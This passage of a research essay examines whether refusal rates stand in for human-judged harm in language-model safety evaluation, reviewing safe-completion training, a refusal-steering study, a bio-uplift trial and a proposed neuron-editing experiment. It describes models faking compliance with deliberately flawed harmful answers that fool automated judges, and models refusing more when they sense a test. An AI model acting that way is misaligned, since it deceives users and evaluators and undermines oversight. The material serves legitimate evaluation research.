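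Human reviewers compared replies to 2,000 real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour. They gave the model trained on safe completions a third fewer ratings of "unsafe", the lowest of four grades, than the matched model trained to refuse. In a second comparison, they rated 90 per cent of replies from GPT-5, the safe-completion model, in the safe half of the scale, compared with 85 per cent of o3's, though these two models differ in much more than their safety training. When the reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completion model in both comparisons.

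These results concern whole models, so they do not show that people consider a refusal riskier than a partial answer to the same request. The argument for that is stronger in mental health. Jafari and colleagues note that a flat refusal can feel dismissive to someone in distress and can fail to mention the crisis services they need. Many people would call a refusal to a suicidal user unsafe even though it contains no harmful instructions.

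OpenAI's results warrant caution, partly because the company tested its own method. It describes the reviewers' ratings as reflecting the general public's view of safety, but it recruited the reviewers for their record on knowledge work and does not report in the main text how often they agreed. In its automated grading, the new training also made the matched model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though the company argues that these extra failures were probably minor.

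The reward formula may have contributed to this. A reply that scores 0.7 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets a reward of 0.7, while a perfectly safe reply that scores 0.5 for helpfulness gets 0.5. Training can therefore reward a slightly unsafe reply more than a safe one, unless the safety grader gives borderline content low scores.

However, the remaining failures seemed milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, an automated grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. A count of unsafe replies would not show this difference.

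### An intervention that adds alternatives to refusals

Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to produce similar replies in *ALTSTEER* by editing a model's internal state instead of training it. They combined this intervention with human labels of harmful content, so their study comes unusually close to providing the evidence needed for the human-agreement claim.

Kwon and colleagues first computed a refusal direction by subtracting the model's average internal state on harmful prompts it answered from its average on harmful prompts it refused. Both sets of prompts were harmful, so this direction should reflect refusal more than harm, unlike Arditi and colleagues' direction. They then computed a second direction from bare refusals and refusals with an explanation and a safe suggestion, using the same prompts for both, and removed from it any overlap with the refusal direction.

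The method adds both directions to the model's internal state while the model writes. The push towards refusal is strongest at the start and fades as the push towards an explanation grows, so the reply is typically a refusal followed by something more useful. The method changes nothing if the model's internal state on the request does not lean towards refusal, which is meant to protect ordinary requests. Llama-3.1-8B still answered 93.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the same share as before.

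The table combines results for 1,345 harmful requests, as labelled by GPT-4o. An "alternative" here can be a safe suggestion, an explanation or a source of support. The first and third rows follow from figures in the paper.

| Replies to harmful requests that | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 85.0% | 84.0% | 90.4% | 90.6% |
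| Offer an alternative | 24.5% | 74.6% | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Offer an alternative but leak harmful content | 2.1% | 13.4% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Offer a safe alternative | 22.4% | 61.1% | 84.3% | 83.1% |

In Llama, the intervention nearly tripled safe alternatives, as intended. But the share of replies that both offered an alternative and leaked harmful content rose from about 2 to 13 per cent, while the refusal rate barely changed. The intervention had little effect in Qwen, which already offered alternatives most of the time.

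Most of Llama's leaks came in replies that also refused. After the intervention, only about 2 per cent of all replies offered an alternative without refusing, so at least 11 of the 13 percentage points of leaks must be replies that declined the request and then included something a wrongdoer could use. These replies belong in the top left cell of the table of four kinds of reply. By GPT-4o's labels, they make P(harm | refused) at least 13 per cent, so it would be badly wrong to assume that this edited model's refusals are harmless.

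A fall in other harmful replies probably did not offset the leaks, because the share of replies that neither refused nor offered an alternative stayed at about 14 per cent. However, GPT-4o counted any detail that could help with the harmful goal as a leak, so some leaks may have been slight.

In one of two checks of these labels against human judgement, Kwon and colleagues had three annotators label 300 replies from the original Llama and two edited versions. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators' majority vote on whether the reply refused in 99.0 per cent of cases, and on whether it offered an alternative in 91.3 per cent.

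For the second check, three annotators who did not see GPT-4o's labels looked for leaked harmful content in 200 replies that offered alternatives, half from this method and half from a competing one. GPT-4o agreed with their majority on 98.0 per cent of the replies (kappa 0.943), and in all four disagreements it flagged a leak that the majority did not. The kappa formula implies chance agreement of about 65 per cent, which fits 43 leaks found by the majority and 47 by GPT-4o. On these counts, GPT-4o found every leak the majority found and raised 4 false alarms among the 157 replies the majority judged clean, a false positive rate of 2.5 per cent.

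GPT-4o did considerably better here than the judges in most other comparisons, probably partly because the annotators used the same written definition of a leak as it did. The check therefore shows that people and GPT-4o applied one rule similarly, not that people using their own judgement would call the same replies harmful. The majority vote also hides any split among the three annotators, and the paper does not report how often they agreed with one another about leaks. It does report agreement between raters for the 300 replies, but it counts GPT-4o as a fourth rater, so the level of agreement among the people alone is unknown.

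The measured leak rate still varied with the choice of judge. When Kwon and colleagues repeated the labelling with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it flagged 15.8 per cent of replies as leaks, compared with 7.7 per cent for GPT-4o. The method produced the most safe alternatives of those tested with either judge, so its ranking depended less on the judge than the absolute numbers did.

### Replies that only look harmful

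A reply can also look dangerous but be harmless. In one example from *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), a model responded to a harmful request with a recipe that relied on two chemicals that don't exist. Most readers would call the reply harmful, although nobody could follow the recipe.

The researchers gave more than 80 models harmful requests and told them to choose whether to refuse, comply, or pretend to comply by giving a false answer. The instructions included arguments and an example for each option. GPT-5 almost never chose to pretend, while some other leading models often did. Among Google's Gemini models, newer and larger versions pretended more often. Across eight versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, the rate ranged from 0 to 19.4 per cent. The researchers found no clear cause for these differences. More capable models were not reliably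 more likely to pretend, and neither written reasoning nor the type of training made a significant difference.

These rates measure how often a model chooses deception when someone presents it as a legitimate option, so they don't estimate how often the model deceives in ordinary use, where nobody lists the options.

The researchers next tested whether automated judges could recognise fake answers. They told the models to write replies that looked harmful but were deliberately flawed, removed the refusals, and had eight judges score the rest from 0 (harmless) to 1. Every judge gave the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of at least 0.77. The StrongREJECT rubric, one of the better judges in comparisons with human raters, gave them 0.98. This is understandable, because the rubric gives higher scores to replies that are specific and convincing, as good fakes are.

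However, the researchers did not try out the instructions to confirm they were useless. A recipe meant to be flawed may still be mostly right by accident, and the researchers cite evidence that models may be better at producing harmful instructions than at falsifying them. Some of the high scores may therefore have been correct.

The researchers used arithmetic questions reworded to sound harmful, because a wrong answer to a question the model can normally solve is good evidence of deliberate deception. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, on examples in which a model stated the same facts honestly or dishonestly. On the arithmetic questions, the probe separated deliberately wrong answers from correct ones very well in QwQ-32B (F1 of 96 out of 100), fairly well in Qwen3-32B (73), and hardly at all in the smaller Qwen3-4B (8).

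The probe flagged at least 99.6 per cent of the fake harmful replies from three large models as dishonest, compared with at most 4.8 per cent of replies to ordinary requests. But the two groups differ in topic as well as honesty, so a probe that responded to dangerous subjects would get much the same result. The arithmetic test is stronger evidence because all the questions sounded harmful. The probe's direction also affects whether the model deceives, since the researchers could lower QwQ-32B's share of deliberately wrong answers to 5 per cent or raise it to 96 per cent by pushing its internal state along that direction.

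The probe gave no useful signal in a model that the researchers had trained to deceive and whose written reasoning did not reflect what it was doing. When a model's written reasoning was accurate, GPT-5 could detect deception about as well as the probe just by reading that reasoning.

Human raters are unlikely to do much better than the judges on technical subjects. The researchers argue that non-experts could not check a chemical recipe, and Chan and colleagues defined informativeness by whether a detail was relevant, not whether it was correct. A panel of ordinary people would therefore probably rate a convincing fake as harmful. If human harm ratings rise after a model is edited, its replies might contain real instructions or convincing fakes. Nobody appears to have tested whether removing refusals makes a model more likely to write fakes.

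### From a harmful text to harm in the world

Accurate instructions add to the danger only if someone can follow them and couldn't have found them elsewhere. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

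Of the 77 people who had language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). The staff who assessed the work did not know which group each participant was in.

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with language models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they observed, they estimate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

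Other results suggest the models helped a little. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of them succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group, although this could be due to chance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

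The participants' records help explain why good written answers did not lead to success in the lab. The models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading.

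Raters may still be right to call such instructions harmful. Nobody in the trial rated individual replies, so it can't show how well harm ratings predict what people manage to do. It also didn't compare a model that refuses with one that doesn't, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm refusals prevent. And it covers only a kind of harm that takes skill and equipment to cause. By contrast, a threatening letter harms the recipient who reads it, and a fraudster can send a deceptive email without any training.

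The trial ended in August 2025, and the models and people's skill in using them have changed since. It left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified others. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, because a more experienced person with newer models and specialised tools might benefit much more than these novices.

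## A study that would connect neurons to human-judged harm

Researchers have already tried most of the steps needed to link neurons to human-judged harm, but in separate studies. Liu and colleagues sorted an edited model's replies by content but generated no replies from their random control. Herring and colleagues edited eight chat models but reported no human ratings. Bosco and Srinivasan showed raters only the request and the reply, but they edited directions rather than neurons. A single study could combine these steps.

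### Prompts and versions of the model

The researchers would collect perhaps 500 harmful requests and 250 benign ones, including some benign requests that sound dangerous. None should come from the set used to choose the neurons, since an edit may work better on those prompts. The harmful requests should range from mild to severe, so that the unedited model answers some of them. The researchers would fix the prompts, the neurons and the definition of harm before reading any replies, so that they couldn't pick whichever definition gave the most striking result.

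Before anyone sees a reply, a panel would judge whether an assistant should decline each request. The study needs these judgements to test whether people agree with the model's refusals.

Every request then goes to three versions of the model: one unedited, one with the chosen neurons edited, and one with the same edit applied to random neurons that match the chosen ones in number in each layer. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used this kind of random-neuron control in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, where they studied neurons linked to a model writing that someone is testing it. They drew the random neurons from outside the 50,000 with the strongest link, which kept weaker versions of the target neurons out of the control.

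Replies from the random control would show how often a trivial disturbance changes a label. Several random sets would be better than one, in case one is unusual. The random neurons may also be less active than the chosen ones, so that editing them disturbs the model less. A further control could match the size of the disturbance.

All three versions write their replies to the end, so that no length limit hides instructions that follow a warning.

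### What the raters do

Three people rate each reply without knowing which version wrote it. They answer four separate questions:

1. Does the reply decline the request?
2. Does it give what the user asked for?
3. Is it accurate?
4. How harmful is it, on a scale with a written description of each point?

A single harm score would conflate whether a response declines, whether it answers the request, and whether it is accurate. A disclaimer followed by instructions both declines and answers. A recipe with invented chemicals appears to answer but is inaccurate, and a warning that hacking is illegal may be accurate without answering the request.

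Each rater should judge the same number of replies from each version. Some raters are consistently stricter than others, as some of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists were, so if the strictest rater read mostly replies from the edited version, the edit would look more harmful than it was. A rater who sees a refusal and a full answer to the same request close together may also exaggerate the difference, so the three replies to each request should be judged by different raters or in separate sessions.

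Ordinary raters can't tell whether a chemical procedure or an exploit would work, so experts in the relevant fields would rate every reply that at least one ordinary rater called harmful, along with a random sample of the rest. The experts' ratings would show how many of the flagged replies are useless and how much harm the ordinary raters missed.

### When a surrogate improves and patients do worse

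In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a result researchers measure in place of the one they care about, usually because it is quicker or cheaper to observe. The refusal rate is similarly a surrogate when researchers use it to draw conclusions about harm.

The best-known warning comes from heart disease. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats had been suppressed by the drugs and gave them either a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (Journal Watch, 1991). *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses the case to illustrate the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment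 improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but worsens the outcome itself.

Doctors learned of the danger only by counting deaths, and philosophers of medicine often cite the case as a reason to trust measured outcomes over reasoning from mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the philosopher Holman's dissenting view that the case is mainly an example of bias from industry funding and can't settle which kind of evidence is better.

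Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict standard for surrogates. A test for whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test for whether they differ on the true endpoint. The surrogate therefore has to capture the treatment's whole effect, so that once we know a patient's history on the surrogate, also knowing which treatment the patient received should not help us predict the outcome.

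One of Prentice's examples uses the complete disappearance of a tumour as a surrogate for survival. The standard requires the death rate to be the same under each treatment among patients whose tumours disappeared, and also among those whose tumours did not. The surrogate fails this standard if one treatment has lethal side effects, because these affect survival without acting through the tumour. It can also fail if one treatment shrinks more tumours without eliminating them, because a yes-or-no measure ignores partial responses.

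### A test for refusals

For neuron edits, the treatment is the version of the model, the surrogate is whether the reply refuses, and the true endpoint is whether people judge the reply harmful. Prentice's standard then becomes

P(harm | refusal status, version) = P(harm | refusal status).

In other words, refusals must be equally harmful in every version, and so must non-refusals. If this holds, the identity that connects refusals with harm reduces to

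change in P(harm) = [P(harm | not refused) − P(harm | refused)] × change in P(not refused),

and the bracket is the same for every version, so the fall in refusals determines the rise in harm.

The invented ablation that cut refusals from 90 to 20 fails this test because the formula predicts a harm rate of 32 per cent, but the rates in the two outcomes were 3 and 75 per cent.

Kwon and colleagues' intervention on Llama appears to fail it too, because the model's refusals contained harmful content more often afterwards even though the refusal rate barely changed.

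A surrogate that fails as a yes-or-no measure may work with more categories. Prentice suggests this for partial tumour responses, and researchers could similarly divide non-refusals into warnings, partial answers and full answers. But categories that describe more of a reply's content come closer to measuring harm directly.

*Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* calls Prentice's definition scientifically sound but impractical for most clinical trials. The definition is more practical for language models, because researchers can get both the refusal and the harm rating from the same reply, without waiting years for an outcome.

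A model that refuses 90 per cent of 100 harmful requests leaves only 10 replies for estimating how often its non-refusals are harmful. If 4 of the 10 are harmful, the 95 per cent interval runs from 12 to 74 per cent, so almost any harm rate after the edit would look compatible with it. The milder requests in the design help because the unedited model will answer more of them.

For the same reason, a non-significant difference doesn't show that the standard holds. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* tested for a treatment effect separately in patients with and without an early relapse or other failure. It found p-values above 0.10 and treated the standard as met. In a neuron study, researchers should instead decide in advance the largest difference they would treat as negligible, such as 5 percentage points, and check that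 the whole interval lies within that limit.

Another difficulty is that the edited and unedited models answer different requests. The unedited model probably answers the mildest requests, while the edited model also answers some severe ones. Harm among non-refusals could therefore rise even if the edit didn't change the content of any given answer. The refusal rate would still be a bad surrogate, but the researchers would be wrong to conclude that the edit made answers more harmful. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* raises the general form of this objection, that Prentice's test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome.

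Most medical trials give each patient one treatment, but researchers can send the same request to every version of a model. They can then look separately at the requests that both the unedited and edited models answered. If harm is higher after the edit on those requests, the reason can't be that the two models answered different sets of requests. The edited model's answers to requests that only it answered show what replaced the refusals.

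Broken replies must also stay in the analysis. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of lorcainide, another heart drug. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 drug patients with recordings had severe irregular heartbeats, compared with 13 of 34 placebo patients. But by then 9 of the 48 drug patients had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo, and the dead had no recordings. A neuron study would have a similar bias if it discarded broken replies and calculated the harm rate from the rest.

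### How many replies

Chance matters a lot when harmful replies are rare. Liu and colleagues counted 3 in 520, or 0.6 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with this count, runs from about 0.1 to 1.7 per cent. At the lower end, 3 or more harmful replies would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time, and at the upper end, 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. The interval allows only for chance, and assumes that the labels are right and the prompts are a fair sample. The 96 replies labelled "unclear" could therefore change the result much more than chance could.

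Finding no harmful replies at all is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate is p, the probability of finding none in 100 replies is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

If a study used 100 prompts per model, as Herring and colleagues did, and found no harmful responses, the true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

To compare two versions, researchers need enough prompts to detect the difference they care about. Suppose that the harm rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent. If the researchers use different prompts for each version, want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise and apply the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about

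n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.01)² ≈ 280

prompts for each version. This formula is an approximation, and an exact test would need about 330.

The proposed study uses the same prompts for each version, so the replies are paired and this calculation no longer applies. Only prompts whose label differs between versions show the direction of the change. Of these, b have a harmful reply only after the edit and c have one only before it. The change in the harm rate is (b − c)/n, where n is the total number of prompts. If the edit has no effect, b and c should be about equal, and McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. With 500 prompts, b = 21 and c = 3, the harm rate rises by 3.6 percentage points and that probability is about 3 in 10,000.

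Pairing usually helps because the same requests tend to draw harmful replies from both versions of the model. If every request that drew a harmful reply before the edit also drew one after it, about 200 prompts would be enough to detect the rise from 1 to 5 per cent. If harm before and after were unrelated, the study would need nearly 290 prompts, and pairing would save nothing. Several replies to one prompt do not count as several prompts, so researchers who estimate uncertainty by resampling should resample whole prompts with all their replies.

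### Calibrating an automated judge for each version

People could read all 2,250 replies in this design. To test more sets of neurons or thousands more prompts, the researchers would need an automated judge, and they could use the human labels to correct its results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample, then applying the standard correction for them.

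The sample has to include replies from each version, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which applying the same correction to two models reversed their ranking. The correction divides by the judge's recall minus its false positive rate, so when that difference is small, any error in the estimated rates has a large effect. The difference was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.09 on the other's. The more accurate model was 4.8 percentage points ahead, but the shared correction made it appear 33 points behind, with a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero.

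The judge in that example was marking biology answers rather than harm, but an edited model could cause the same problem. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calibrated a judge on one system's replies and checked it on small samples from others. The calibration worked for three similar or ordinary systems, but it gave a deliberately unhelpful one scores that were 0.31 too high on average. An edited model that no longer refuses but gives little help may be closer to that system than to an ordinary chatbot. But the study used GPT-5's ratings as its standard, so it is better evidence for the method of checking than for any judge's agreement with people.

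Fiedler found a different estimate more stable than the standard correction. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

estimate = h + λ × (j_rest − j_sample).

Here h is the share of the labelled sample that people call harmful. The two j terms are the shares that the judge flags, one among the remaining replies and the other in the labelled sample. The weight λ is small when the judge is poor.

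Suppose the edited model writes 1,000 replies and people label a random 200. They call 8 of them (4 per cent) harmful. The judge flags 24 of the same 200 (12 per cent), including 7 of the 8 harmful ones, and flags 14 per cent of the other 800. The weight on the judge's flags is then about 0.3, so the estimate is 4 + 0.3 × (14 − 12) = 4.6 per cent. The judge adds little because most of its flags are false alarms. At best, it improves precision about as much as labelling another 60 replies would.

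When harm is this rare, it is more efficient for raters to read every reply the judge flags and a random sample of the others. If they find nothing harmful in a sample of 200 from 860 unflagged replies, probably no more than about 13 of the 860 (1.5 per cent) are harmful. The raters shouldn't know which replies the judge flagged.

### What the possible results would mean

In the table, each change is relative to the random control, and the requests are harmful unless stated otherwise.

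| Result of the edit | Refusal-wording claim | Harmful-delivery claim | Human-agreement claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall and accurate, harmful answers rise | Supported | Supported | Supported for these requests if the panel also wanted them declined |
| Refusals fall, and any rise in harm is negligible because most new replies are warnings | Supported | Evidence against it | Depends on the panel's ratings of the requests |
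| Refusals fall, but most new replies are broken or wrong | Supported, though general damage may be the cause | Unsettled, since the model may lack the ability | Depends on the panel's ratings of the requests |
| Refusals stay level, but more of them contain harmful content | Not supported | Supported | Refusals by the edited model are a poor sign of safety |
| Refusals of benign requests fall and the new answers are harmless | Supported for benign requests | Not supported by these requests | Evidence against it, since the unedited model declined requests that people think harmless |

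If the random control changes as much as the edited model, the experiment supports neither of the first two claims about these particular neurons.

The claim that the model's refusals agree with human judgments of harm depends mostly on the unedited model's replies and the panel's ratings of the requests. Editing the neurons adds information about what the model can write when it doesn't refuse.

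If the refusal rate passed the surrogate test, that would be a separate finding. It would mean that the refusal rate could have been measured instead of harm for this edit, but not necessarily for another. Prentice makes the same point about blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for comparing drugs that lower it but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

### What the study would leave out

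Even a clear result would apply only to one model and one set of prompts. Liu and colleagues' ablation had no effect on the first-token score in Gemma-2-9B, so the same edit may have different effects in another model family. Cancer researchers distinguish a surrogate that predicts individual patients' outcomes from one where a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes how they test for both, using data on individual patients from several trials. A similar test for neurons would repeat the study on many models and edits, and check whether larger falls in refusals go with larger rises in harm.

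Backup mechanisms make a negative result hard to interpret, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss of the chosen neurons. The researchers could also edit the suspected backup, but they would first have to find it, and a larger edit is more likely to damage the model.

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues cite earlier work that associates a model's recognition that it is being tested with more refusals. In their own experiments on QwQ-32B, they held 5,000 neurons linked to this recognition at their ordinary average activation. The model almost stopped writing that it was being tested, and it refused less. But refusals fell even in replies where it had never mentioned a test, and the written mentions explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall. About half of the fall came from a part of the neurons' output that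 lies along the refusal direction, so the neurons affect refusal partly in a direct way. The experiment doesn't show how much less the model would refuse in ordinary use, but it gives researchers a reason to include requests that resemble real conversations rather than benchmark items.

The study would also not show how often people act on harmful replies or what the unedited model would have written if it had not refused.

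### Cost, exposure and publication

The ratings would be fairly cheap. At the price Souly and colleagues paid, about 37 cents a rating, three ratings for each of 2,250 replies would cost about $2,500. Rating full-length replies on four questions would take longer, and experts charge much more, so the real cost might be several times higher. If money is short, testing fewer sets of neurons would be better than dropping the random control or shortening the replies.

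The burden on raters is more serious. Some would read racist abuse, detailed threats or encouragement to commit suicide, possibly for hours. They should know this before they agree, be able to refuse whole topics without losing pay, and have access to support and a daily limit on reading. If many people avoid a topic, those who remain may be unusually tolerant of it, so the researchers should report who rated each topic. Using an automated judge to select replies can reduce the reading, but it would miss some harm.

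The researchers could leave out requests about the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. They can test the link between refusals and harm on fraud, harassment and ordinary hacking, where a leaked reply would do far less damage. The result would not cover the subjects that worry people most, but a small group of vetted experts could study those separately.

Publication involves a similar trade-off. To check the statistics, other researchers need the ratings, the instructions to raters and the results for each version. They don't need the harmful replies or the list of neurons for that, although they would need the list to repeat the edit exactly. Withholding the list from the public gives limited protection, because methods for removing refusals from open models are already widely known. It also does little to hinder replication if the researchers share the list privately with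 people who want to repeat the work.
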